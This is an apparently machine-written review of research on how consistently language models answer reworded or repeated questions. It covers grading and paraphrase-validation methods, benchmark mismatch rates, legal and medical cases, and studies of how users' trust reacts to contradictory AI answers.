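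When there is no reference answer, researchers often test whether two answers imply each other, and group them together if they do. According to *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), this test matched human grouping on 80% to 89% of pairs. The test fails when one answer has more detail than the other. For example, it separates "Queens, New York" from "New York City" as Richard Feynman's birthplace, though both are correct, because the first implies the second but not the reverse. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a worse case, in which several answers correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital but added invented details. The test treated nearly unanimous answers as almost complete disagreement until the researchers used a program to extract the short answer first.

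Similarity scores tend to make the opposite error. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, took correct answers and changed only the key fact. A standard tool for comparing sentences still gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1, because they shared a topic and most of their words. Such a tool would hide real changes of answer. The implication test gave pairs of correct answers with very different lengths an average of only 0.29, so it would report changes that never happened. It can also group answers that differ. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs that such a test had grouped together and found that 8% were clearly grouped in error.

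The chance of a grading error grows with the number of wordings. If a model answers all nine wordings of a question correctly, and the grader rejects 2% of correct answers at random, the chance that at least one answer is marked wrong is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. Faghih and colleagues reduced this risk for factual questions by using four judge models and accepting a label only if at least three agreed, including the two stronger ones.

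Turney's argument is about users, so even a perfect grader might not measure what matters for it. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in a study with 2,976 participants that automatic measures typically did not match people's ratings of consistency very well. They recommend using human ratings more widely.

### How the number of wordings changes the score

As a tester adds wordings, strict accuracy can only fall and at-least-one accuracy can only rise. If a model answers 90% of a question's possible wordings correctly and is tested on 5 random ones, it has a 59% chance of answering all of them correctly. That chance drops to 35% with 10 wordings and 12% with 20, so a strict accuracy figure means little unless the number of wordings is also reported.

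Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, deal with this by calculating both measures for a fixed number of wordings, *k*, even when some questions have more. If a model answered *c* of a question's *m* wordings correctly, the chance that *k* of them, chosen at random without repeats, were all correct is the number of ways to choose *k* from *c* divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from *m*. For question 3 in the example, with 3 correct wordings out of 5, there are 3 all-correct pairs among 10 possible pairs, so the chance for *k* = 2 is 30%. Averaging over the four questions gives:

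| Wordings counted (*k*) | All correct | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 27.5% | 80% |
| 4 | 25% | 90% |
| 5 | 25% | 100% |

The answers are the same in every row, but the gap between the two measures grows from zero to 75 points. The choice of measure can also affect which model looks better. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average accuracy, the two measures at *k* = 5 gave opposite rankings for 62 pairs.

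Testing several wordings need not take more queries than an ordinary test, because a tester can put two wordings of half the questions to a model instead of one wording of every question. In simulations with their own data, Faghih and colleagues found that this method estimated average accuracy about as precisely as an ordinary test estimates accuracy, except on a set of only 106 questions. With 600 or more questions, it also gave good estimates of both measures at *k* = 2. Estimates at *k* = 3 were less dependable, especially for strict accuracy.

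Some of the disagreement between wordings would have appeared without any rewording. When the researchers repeated a test of 902 maths questions at temperature zero, with the same wordings and settings, the answers to between 1.2% and 2.3% of the paraphrases changed from right to wrong or the reverse, depending on the model. Each question had about seven wordings, so these changes altered the proportion answered correctly for 5.5% to 11.6% of the questions. A tester therefore needs a repeated run of identical wordings as a baseline. In a separate comparison that used sampling, answers differed more often between wordings than between repeated runs of one wording in 11 of 12 combinations of model and data set. For one model, the rates were 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% between repeated runs.

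### Checking the paraphrases

All these measures assume that the paraphrases ask the same question as the original. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gave human validators a checklist of changes that make a reworded statement invalid. These include a flipped negation, a different number or name, a reversed comparison, a swap of subject and object, and a change of modality, such as from "may" to "must". The validators corrected each faulty paraphrase rather than discarding it, so the test set was not limited to sentences that were easy to reword.

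Automatic filters change the mix of paraphrases. In their first study, Faghih and colleagues asked for particular kinds of change, such as reordered clauses or a casual tone, and capped word overlap with the original at 80%. That cap excludes most one-word changes to long questions, the changes closest to Turney's "slight change".

Because one model both wrote and checked these paraphrases, a misreading could pass both stages. When the researchers also required approval from a second, independent model, agreement with human judges on school maths problems rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. Mismatch rates changed little, which is good evidence that faulty paraphrases did not cause most mismatches.

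A human check of rewordings is more convincing when the judges don't know which result would help the researchers. For *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three people independently judged whether 328 reworded instructions kept their original meaning, and found that 97.3% did. They did this before anyone had tested a model on the instructions. Their guidelines did not indicate which verdict would favour the data set, but all three belonged to the same research group.

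Human judges do not always agree on whether a paraphrase is valid. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), annotators who judged switches between active and passive voice had a kappa of 0.51 for one model's paraphrases and 0.33 for another's. Agreement on synonym replacements was also low. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which would have been high if most of the paraphrases were valid, and this may explain part of the low scores.

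A paraphrase can also keep the meaning and the correct answer but make the question easier. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) audited 400 generated paraphrases and gives the example of a problem about someone who had five pen pals and stopped writing to two. The paraphrase mentioned "the remaining 3", which does the subtraction for the model. A check of meaning may well accept this paraphrase because the correct answer is the same, but a model that solves only the paraphrase is not necessarily inconsistent. Six of the 400 paraphrases stopped mid-sentence, all in the data set with the longest questions.

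Even a low rate of faulty paraphrases can distort measures that depend on every wording. If 3% of paraphrases are faulty and each question has eight, about 22% of questions will have at least one faulty paraphrase, assuming the faults are independent. Average accuracy can then be wrong by at most 3 percentage points, but strict accuracy and the rate of any disagreement could be wrong by as many as 22. Testing only a few valid paraphrases can make a model look more stable than it is, while faulty paraphrases, grading errors and variation between runs can make it look less stable.

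## How often current language models change their answers when a question is reworded

Rewording a question rarely moves a language model's overall accuracy by more than about five percentage points. The share of individual questions whose results change is larger, because gains and losses partly cancel out in the overall score. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model, the subject and the kind of rewording, and most published figures come from models older than those in use in December 2026.

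### GPT-4.1 and twelve other models

In a study published in July 2026, Faghih and colleagues tested whether 13 models changed their answers when questions were reworded. The questions came from four standard test sets: SimpleQA (obscure facts), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), GSM8K (school maths) and MATH-500 (harder maths). The software always selected the most probable token, so random sampling could not change the answers.

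Average accuracy across the wordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away. On school maths it was lower for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points, but on TruthfulQA it was higher for five of them. Models may have seen these public benchmarks in training, and memorising the original wording could explain the drops. Faghih and colleagues point out that memorisation cannot explain why models often failed the original wording but answered a paraphrase correctly.

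A model's overall accuracy can stay almost the same when questions are reworded, even though its results on individual questions change. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, solved 94.0% of 970 school maths problems in their original wording, and its majority accuracy across the wordings was 93.6%. The original result differed from the majority result on 30 problems, a mismatch rate of 3.1%. The paper's detailed figures imply that 17 of these flips (changes that come from wording alone) went from right to mostly wrong and 13 from wrong to mostly right, a net loss of only four problems.

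The paper's main table reports that 15.1% of the problems had mixed results, meaning correct answers to some wordings and incorrect answers to others. That figure is probably too low. Strict accuracy (the share of problems answered correctly in every wording) plus the mixed share must equal the share answered correctly in at least one wording, which was 96.5%. A more detailed table gives a strict accuracy of 70.0% and implies a mixed share of 26.5%, which add up to 96.5%. Another table gives a strict accuracy of 87.2%, but adding 15.1% to that gives more than 100%.

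The highest disagreement rate in the main table has the same discrepancy. The main table gives 47% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on school maths, but the detailed table implies 65%. The same model also had the highest mismatch rate, 23%, on the harder maths problems, and the tables agree on that figure.

GPT-4.1's own mismatch rate varied widely between subjects:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Mismatch rate |
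|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% |

The benchmark with the smallest change in average accuracy, SimpleQA, has the highest mismatch rate.

In October 2026, Faghih and colleagues reported results for more than twenty models, with each answer graded as correct or incorrect. The median model answered correctly in some wordings but not others on 20% of school maths problems, 37% of questions on MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge) and 55% of questions on TruthfulQA. On SimpleQA the figure was only 6%, because most models got nearly every question wrong in every wording.

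### Flips between answering and declining

The July study labelled answers to SimpleQA and TruthfulQA questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model's output is "I don't know" for one wording and a wrong answer for another, that counts as a flip, even though the two outputs don't contradict each other.

The smallest model tested on SimpleQA declined to answer about 90% of the questions in their original wording and got essentially all the rest wrong. Its mismatch rate was still 9.1%, and practically all of those changes must have been between declining and giving a wrong answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, declined 55.8% of the original questions but an average of 63.6% across all wordings. Its wrong answers fell from 24.4% to 19.1% and its correct answers from 19.8% to 17.4%.

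A few models look very stable because they decline most questions. Qwen-2.5 7B had a mismatch rate of 1.8% on SimpleQA, but it declined 97% of the questions. The rates also miss changes from one wrong fact to another, since both answers get the same label. The mismatch rates on factual questions therefore include some changes that a user might not mind and leave out others that would look bad.

Flips between declining and answering still matter to anyone who relies on the result, because the phrasing of the question may determine whether the user receives a false statement or "I don't know."

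### Larger models and models that reason first

The July study tested six Qwen-3 models of different sizes, with and without a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The table gives the mismatch rates for two of the benchmarks.

| Parameters | School maths, no reasoning | School maths, reasoning | Obscure facts, no reasoning | Obscure facts, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
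| 0.6 billion | 17.7% | 12.5% | 9.1% | 28.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 11.4% | 7.2% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 4 billion | 5.7% | 3.8% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| 8 billion | 4.8% | 2.8% | 16.3% | 20.2% |
| 14 billion | 3.3% | 3.1% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| 32 billion | 4.1% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

Larger models were generally more stable on school maths, but the gains stopped at 14 billion parameters. When the models answered without reasoning, the largest had a higher mismatch rate than the next largest on three of the four benchmarks.

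Reasoning reduced mismatch on school maths at every size, but on obscure facts it increased mismatch for four of the six models, plausibly because working step by step helps a model solve a sum but can't supply a fact it never learned. Reasoning also made the smallest model decline to answer 38% of the time instead of 90%. It mostly gave wrong answers in place of those refusals, so there were many more answers that could change when a question was reworded. Fewer refusals can't explain the result for the 8-billion-parameter model, which declined more often when it reasoned.

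The table's columns with and without reasoning cover somewhat different questions (813 and 1,042 in total for the 8-billion-parameter model on SimpleQA), so small differences in the table mean little. The October study compared the two modes on the same questions and also found mixed effects. Averaged over the six model sizes, reasoning raised strict accuracy on school maths from 70.5% to 78.3% but lowered it on MMLU from 51.6% to 40.6%. Ordinary accuracy on MMLU fell by only 3 points, and the 8-billion-parameter model gained 6.2 points of ordinary accuracy there while losing 4.4 points of strict accuracy.

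### Multiple-choice questions and looser rewordings

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested far more questions with less checking. They had a language model write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and gave them to 34 models. On average, a model chose two or more different options for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. It chose three different options for only 1.6% to 4.8% of questions, and four even less often.

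Most models were less accurate on the paraphrases (28 of the 34 on MMLU, for instance), but their ranking barely changed. Testing with one wording can therefore show a good deal about which of two models is better overall, unless their scores are close.

The average in this study probably understates how often a useful model changes its choice. Several of the weakest models had identical scores on every benchmark, all close to the 25% expected from guessing, as they would if each always chose the same option. Such models would lower the average by never changing their answers. More consistent models tended to be less accurate among those with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51), but more accurate among larger ones (0.79). However, Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand, so some answers may have changed because the rewording altered the question's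 meaning.

Looser rewordings produce much larger effects. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, gave eight models an average of about 20 versions of each problem. One of the eight, GPT-OSS-20B, solved 94.8% of school maths problems in their original wording, but solved only 38.0% in every wording. Faghih and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark and found an accuracy of 94.0%, but a strict accuracy of 66.9% in their detailed table. The larger number of wordings in *The Wording Effect* explains part of the gap between 38.0% and 66.9%.

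The kind of rewording probably explains much of the rest. Thakur and colleagues rewrote problems for an artist or a chef, added irrelevant text, and in some cases removed content or added ambiguity. A language model checked that the correct answer stayed the same, but no person did. In one example, a problem about the thickness of four books becomes a series of questions, and the tested model replies that it has too little information. One question in the shortened version printed in the paper is how much thinner the third book is than the second, a fact given in the original problem. If the full version also left that fact out, the model's reply was reasonable. These results show how models handle messy requests, but they are weak evidence about paraphrases that ask for exactly the same information.

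Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose many more correct answers from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain. Much of this difference follows from where the models start, since a model with 95% accuracy can gain at most 5 points but can lose up to 95.

### Asking the same question ten times

Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a study in which Mesut Cicek and colleagues took 719 hypotheses from business journals and asked ChatGPT whether research had supported each one. They sent each prompt ten times with identical wording. Accuracy was 76.5% with ChatGPT-3.5 in 2024 and 80% with ChatGPT-5 mini in 2025, but ChatGPT was consistently right on only 73% of the hypotheses. For several, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

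The study measures variation between runs, not the effect of wording. The judgements were also hard to reduce to one word, because research often supports a hypothesis only under certain conditions.

Newer models can give much steadier answers when a question is repeated. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict how particular people would answer survey questions, ten times per person, with randomness set low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between runs was about 0.97 or higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.77 on one survey question and 0.60 on another.

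In the October study by Faghih and colleagues, rewording a question changed more answers than repeating it did, even with sampling switched off. Repeated runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, while different wordings differed in up to 16.4%.

### Insurance contracts and tissue slides

A single changed answer can decide a legal case. Kevin Newsom, a US federal judge, has asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute about an in-ground trampoline. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give stable answers to this kind of question. For each of 138 short scenarios about insurance claims, they asked 15 models, including GPT-4, whether the policy covered the claim, putting the question in nine different forms.

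In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model reached both conclusions, covered and not covered, at least once across the nine forms. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion in all nine forms for only five of the 138 scenarios, but in at least eight forms for 68.

The headline figure exaggerates the effect of ordinary rewording. One form of the question asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the person was *not* covered, which people also find hard to follow. Asking whether the model disagreed that the person *was* covered produced the minority conclusion 61% of the time, versus 9% for a plain yes-or-no question. Without the four most disruptive forms, the models were unanimous in 33% of cases. Many of the models also had no training in following instructions, and three of the 15 gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios when asked the plain question.

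Two-thirds of the cases still received both conclusions under the five milder forms. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party to a lawsuit could try different prompts until one gave the desired answer.

In medicine, *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue slides. Paraphrasing changed between 8% and 23% of their answers but had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy. The most stable system, SlideChat, still changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence introducing the task varied.

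SlideChat was also about as accurate when the researchers removed the slide. Its relative stability is therefore weak evidence of how well it reads tissue. A pathologist who noticed only that it usually repeated its answer could easily trust it too much.

### How much of the instability comes from grading

The strongest objection to figures like these is that the instability may come from the grading rather than the models. Many multiple-choice tests ignore what the model writes and count the option it assigns the highest probability as its answer. Changing the instructions from lettered options to numbered ones can shift those probabilities in ways that have little to do with whether the model would write the correct answer. Grading programs that require an exact match can also mark a correct answer wrong because it is worded differently.

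Hua and colleagues tested this with seven models and six benchmarks. Besides the large drop in variation described earlier, they found that better grading made rankings more stable. On a set of science questions, the average correlation between the rankings of four models under different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92 when a language model graded the written answers. A second language model gave nearly the same grades. On maths problems, where the grading program already recognised equivalent expressions such as 1/4 and 0.25, both grading methods showed similarly little sensitivity to wording. Companies also train these models on instructions in many formats, which is consistent with the objection.

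This is good evidence that older studies overstated how much instructions affect total scores, but weaker evidence about individual questions. Hua and colleagues varied only the instructions, not the questions, and the grades people gave still changed for about a quarter of the questions. The share ranged from 12% for SimpleQA to 48% for a set of very hard science questions, although each sample was small.

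The objection about strict grading mostly doesn't apply to the results from Faghih and colleagues. Their judge models did not require an exact match, and in maths they treated equivalent numbers as the same. Their finding that total accuracy changes little also agrees with Hua and colleagues, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Strict grading also can't explain why ChatGPT answered "true" and then "false" to the same prompt.

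The multiple-choice figures from Lunardi and colleagues are more vulnerable to grading error, because they took the most probable first token as the model's answer. They did keep the instructions and answer format fixed, which removes one source of error that Hua and colleagues identified. The legal study's odd question forms are a bigger problem than its grading. It also used first-token probabilities, but Purushothama and colleagues found these more dependable than answers they extracted by hand.

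### Models from late 2026

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no test of late-2026 models on reworded questions that have right answers. The newest model in the tests by Faghih and colleagues is GPT-5.4-Mini. On a benchmark where models choose a software function and fill in its inputs, its average accuracy across wordings was nearly the same as that of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but its success depended less on the wording. Given five randomly chosen wordings of a task, it was 9.6 percentage points more likely to succeed on all five. It was also 6.8 points less likely to succeed on at least one, so there were fewer tasks it could do at all.

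*AlienBench* (2026) asked models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to invent a creature from another planet, and scored how novel the result was. Across six wordings of the request, GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. This doesn't settle how often rewording changes current models' answers. The request has no right answer, and some of the range is due to chance because each new wording got only ten responses. The wordings also differ slightly in meaning, since an "organism" can be a plant or a microbe and a "creature" usually isn't.

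*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four language models on rewordings of 262 dilemmas, which two language models had approved. The tested models showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they put one consideration first. This result is an average, so it doesn't show whether individual answers changed.

The older figures may not hold for current models. Stronger models generally flipped less on the same questions, so current ones would probably flip less on school maths. But GPT-4.1's mismatch rate was more than four times as high on obscure facts as on school maths, and people may well ask stronger models harder questions. If flips mostly happen where a model's top two answers are nearly tied, as the tests with misspelled French questions suggest, a better model will still flip on questions near the limit of what it can answer.

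## How people react when an AI gives them different answers

People think less of an AI when they see it contradict itself, and some become less willing to adopt its answer. The evidence comes from a handful of studies, most of them small. None of them had users reword a question and get a different answer, which is the situation Turney described. Users also can't react to a contradiction unless they notice it, and someone who asks a question only once won't see one.

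### Conflicting passages about Nobel laureates

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people in the US and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Only about 20% of people in a pilot had answered correctly. Participants gave their own answer, then read one, two or three short passages from an AI assistant. Some passages named the United Kingdom, which is correct, and others named Germany. The researchers had generated the passages with ChatGPT and edited them to differ in their main answer and related details. Participants couldn't look anything up. They answered three questions about what they had read and rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale.

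People who read conflicting passages gave the AI lower ratings. After allowing for other differences between the groups, such as the share of passages that were correct, conflict lowered the rating by about 0.16 standard deviations (β = −0.16, 95% CI −0.23 to −0.09). The effect was small, but it appeared with both two passages (−0.18) and three (−0.13). One participant wrote, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer." Another thought the reasoning seemed sound even though the passages disagreed. A few supposed the AI had become confused, as a person might.

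This supports Turney's third premise, that conflicting answers take away a basis for trust. Most of the participants had no knowledge of their own to compare the answers with, and his argument should apply best to such people. Rating what an AI can do is not quite the same as trusting it, so it helps that Lee and colleagues also recorded what people did. The table shows how many participants adopted the AI's answer, counting only those whose own first answer differed from it. Where three passages disagreed, the AI's answer is the one that two of them gave.

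| Passages shown | AI right, person wrong at first | AI wrong, person right at first |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 adopted it | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agreed | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three that agreed | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Three, two against one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When nothing contradicted the AI's answer, 54 of 57 people adopted it. Of the 19 who had been right, 18 gave up their answer for a wrong one. When one passage contained a different answer from the rest, 38 of 54 people adopted the majority answer. Adoption fell by about the same amount whether the majority answer was right (to 71%) or wrong (to 69%), so the conflict made people more reluctant to follow the AI but did not help them tell when they should.

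Chance could explain the gap in the fairest comparison, between people who read three passages that agreed (19 of 21) and people who read three that didn't (38 of 54), because the groups were so small. People who kept their own answer also weren't always ignoring the AI, since the dissenting passage sometimes supported that answer. One participant saw that one of two passages matched their first answer and took this as a sign that it could be correct.

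Lee and colleagues also report that conflict improved comprehension (β = 0.13). People who read consistent and conflicting passages had similar average scores, and the benefit appears only after statistical adjustment for factors such as the share of correct passages. The benefit came from the questions about the main answer and about a detail that varied with it. A third question, about a detail that was the same in every passage, showed no benefit. Some participants said the differences had made them stop and think, which fits this pattern. But scores also rose with the share of correct passages, so "comprehension" here seems to depend partly on whether people ended up with the true answer, as well as how well they understood the text.

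The benefit was clear with two passages but not significant with three. Many people who read three seem to have simply chosen the most common answer. One felt confident in a wrong answer because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Lee and colleagues suspect that three passages were also too much to read carefully. They recommend showing one answer from models more than about 90% accurate and two from less accurate ones. But in simulations that reused their data, people who saw a single passage rated the AI highest at every level of accuracy, so a company that wants its product to look capable has little reason to show a second answer.

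The experiment used one question and put the passages side by side, where a contradiction is hard to miss. It probably also made contradictions look more common than they are. In a preliminary study, the researchers got 60 pairs of answers from ChatGPT by repeating a question, rewording it or asking whether the first answer was correct. The most common difference within a pair was in phrasing alone.

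### Answers that differ only in style

Differences in style may bother people too. In *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy (2026) gave 31 graduate students 16 verbal reasoning questions and a chatbot to help with them. Researchers secretly sent the chatbot's replies from a script, in four styles: short bullet points with ticks and crosses, long explanations, lists that put the least relevant point first, and vague hints without a definite answer.

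Students who noticed more inconsistency said it damaged their trust more. The rank correlation (ρ) was 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. They also reported more harm to their learning (ρ = 0.50). But neither noticing inconsistency (ρ = 0.07) nor losing trust (ρ = 0.13) had a detectable relationship with how many questions they got right.

Lower trust despite unchanged performance resembles the case of Turney's engineers, who lost confidence in trees that predicted well. But the study can't show that inconsistency caused the loss of trust. Every student saw the same four styles, so the study could only compare students who noticed more inconsistencies with students who noticed fewer. A generally critical student might report both more inconsistencies and a greater loss of trust. The survey also asked whether inconsistencies had affected students'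 trust, and a student who noticed none would have little to report, so some correlation was likely from the start. With only 31 students, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship with accuracy.

It is unclear whether the students objected to the variation itself. When the researchers asked what had affected their comprehension, 86% of those who answered chose unstructured replies, 72% chose ambiguous replies, and 48% chose inconsistency. A vague hint helps less than a clear explanation, even if the chatbot gives vague hints every time.

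### Ten answers at once

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, took the same idea further by showing people ten GPT-4 answers to one question on a single screen. They gave each of 19 people, nearly all graduate students, one of four questions. At different points in the session, each participant saw a single answer, ten answers without highlighting, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted in colour. After each display, they rated their trust in the system, how human it seemed and how hard the task had been.

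The number of answers had no significant effect on any of these ratings. A study with 19 participants could have missed a fairly large effect, so this result alone is weak evidence that there was none. The interviews suggest that people reacted to whether the ten answers agreed, which may also explain why the averages hardly moved.

One question was whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. The ten answers gave different explanations but the same conclusion, and some participants became more confident. One said, after getting the same main answer every time, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another group saw GPT-4 give contradictory answers to a riddle about which of three women has an elder brother. One participant in that group said a single answer would have been easier to trust, but after seeing several different ones decided that "it has no idea what it's talking about." If agreement raised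 trust in one group and disagreement lowered it in another, the average across all four questions would show little change. Swoopes and colleagues had only four or five people per question, too few to test this properly.

Some participants liked the variation. One who had asked who invented the light bulb thought the differing answers showed how much the model knew. Another, who had asked for advice about work-life balance, said a person asked ten times would also vary their answer, and that more answers meant more chance of finding one to approve of. This fits Lee and See's view that automation loses trust when it behaves differently from what people expect, since people expect a riddle to have one answer but advice to include several reasonable options.

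The riddle also shows that the most common answer can be wrong. Eight of the ten answers printed in the paper name Keira first, but she is the oldest child in her family, so she can't have an elder brother.

### What a test of rewording would need

The researchers arranged for all these participants to see different answers. A user who gets a different answer after rewording a question themselves may assume that the new wording asked for something slightly different, and blame their own phrasing. They also see the answers one after the other, perhaps days apart, and have to remember the first one.

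An experiment could reproduce this fairly easily. People would type a question, reword it and randomly receive either the same answer or a different one. Both versions of the system would have to be right equally often, or the researchers couldn't tell whether people were reacting to the change or to the errors. They would measure how much people trusted the system and whether they adopted its next answer. If Turney is right, people should trust the steady version more and adopt its next answer more often, even though it is no more accurate.

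The closest thing to counterevidence is a 2023 study by Xu and colleagues, in which people who searched with ChatGPT reported more trust than people who used Google, even though ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent. But it compared two kinds of tool, and people may have preferred the chatbot for its convenience or fluent prose. The study does not show how much they would have trusted a chatbot that gave consistent answers.

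### Whether users notice

The researchers deliberately changed the style of the replies throughout the session, yet the graduate students who saw four styles rated how often they had noticed inconsistencies at 1.97 on average, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). A changed fact should often be harder to notice in ordinary use, because the user has to ask again and compare the answers.

Users questioned an answer in 28.7% of their replies in the recorded conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, and these replies clustered in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five replies to a checkable claim, users questioned about 70% or more of the answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were more than twice as likely to fall into that tenth as those about writing (14.0% against 5.2%), perhaps because users can see straight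 away when code doesn't work. The classification has no category for reworded questions, so it gives no estimate of how often people reword a question or what they do when the answer changes.

Users can also check an answer elsewhere. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six hard factual questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could use any source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two people consulted sources other than AI for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers.

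Trust did make a difference, as people who trusted chatbots more checked less. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people had before the task, but participants rated their trust afterwards, so those who had noticed the chatbot make an error may have given lower ratings because of it. The setting probably encouraged checking as well, since every question came with a search button and participants knew that the extension was recording them.

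Participants could also send the chatbot further messages, but the most common choice was to send none for any of the six questions. Some people opened another AI tool, which can also reveal conflicting answers. These people tended to answer more accurately, while visiting ordinary websites showed no such association.

If many users neither check answers nor ask again, they could keep relying on a system long after it starts giving wrong answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with psychology students. Each student answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against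 the student's own answer.

In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of them gave in to an adviser that had been right every time, and 61% gave in to one that had been wrong every time. In the second experiment, nobody told students the correct answers, and the adviser's record made almost no difference, with 90% giving in to the adviser that had been right and 89% to the one that had been wrong.

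The students had little confidence in their own answers to those final questions, which made them easy to persuade. In a third experiment, each student's final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among students who received no feedback, 48% still gave up their correct answer on the advice of an adviser that had always been wrong, compared with 38% when the adviser had always been right. Chance could explain the difference.

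These students relied on the chatbot almost at once, although the instructions warned them that it might be wrong. Their reliance started high and fell only when feedback exposed the errors. Turney's remark that any oracle is hard to trust may have been true of factory engineers in the 1990s, but it poorly describes how students treat a fluent chatbot.

The same results suggest why a changed answer could matter a good deal to users who see it. Someone who can't check an answer can't easily spot an ordinary error, because a wrong answer looks much like a right one. But even a user who knows nothing about the subject can see that two contradictory answers can't both be right. Jones and colleagues mention self-contradiction as a possible warning sign for users who get no feedback, but they did not test it. Their adviser had instructions to defend one answer throughout each conversation, so students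 probably saw few contradictions.

Users may notice a warning and still not change what they do. Without feedback, students still estimated that the adviser with the all-wrong record had made more errors than the one with the all-right record (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally often. The lower ratings in the study by Lee and colleagues might also fade by the next question. Each participant used the AI only once, so the study did not test this.

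### Two judges who asked again

In 2024, two American judges each asked a chatbot the same question several times, got slightly different answers and drew opposite conclusions. Neither judge changed the wording, so the differences arose between runs.

Schopf (2024), in *In re Weber*, had to decide whether a trustee had harmed a trust by keeping a house in the Bahamas. An expert witness for the trust's beneficiary had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to cross-check his estimate of the losses. He could not remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot worked, so Schopf asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The same query produced $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000 on three court computers.

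The highest and lowest figures differ by about 0.3%. Schopf accepted that this was not much, but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence. He also asked Copilot whether it was reliable, and it answered "You bet" before recommending a second opinion from an expert. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence, and that it should first go through a hearing on whether experts in the field generally accept the method. The variation did not decide the case, because Schopf had already rejected the expert's figures for other reasons. For example, the expert counted losses from 2004, although the trust did not own the house until 2008.

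The other judge was Kevin Newsom, who had earlier asked chatbots what "landscaping" means. Rosenbaum (2024) wrote the court's main opinion in *United States v. Deleon*, an appeal by a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. The question was whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier, which would justify a longer sentence. Precedent required the court to say he had. Newsom agreed with the result but wrote separately, arguing that the precedent was wrong and that chatbots could help interpret phrases that dictionaries do not define.

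Newsom asked Claude for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", then asked again and got a slightly different definition. The change "rocked me back on my heels a little bit", he wrote. A printed dictionary doesn't change its definition within seconds, and he worried that the model might have no accurate idea of how people use the phrase. So he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, starting a new conversation every time. The 30 answers differed in length and in their examples, but all of them involved physical force or a tangible device or barrier.

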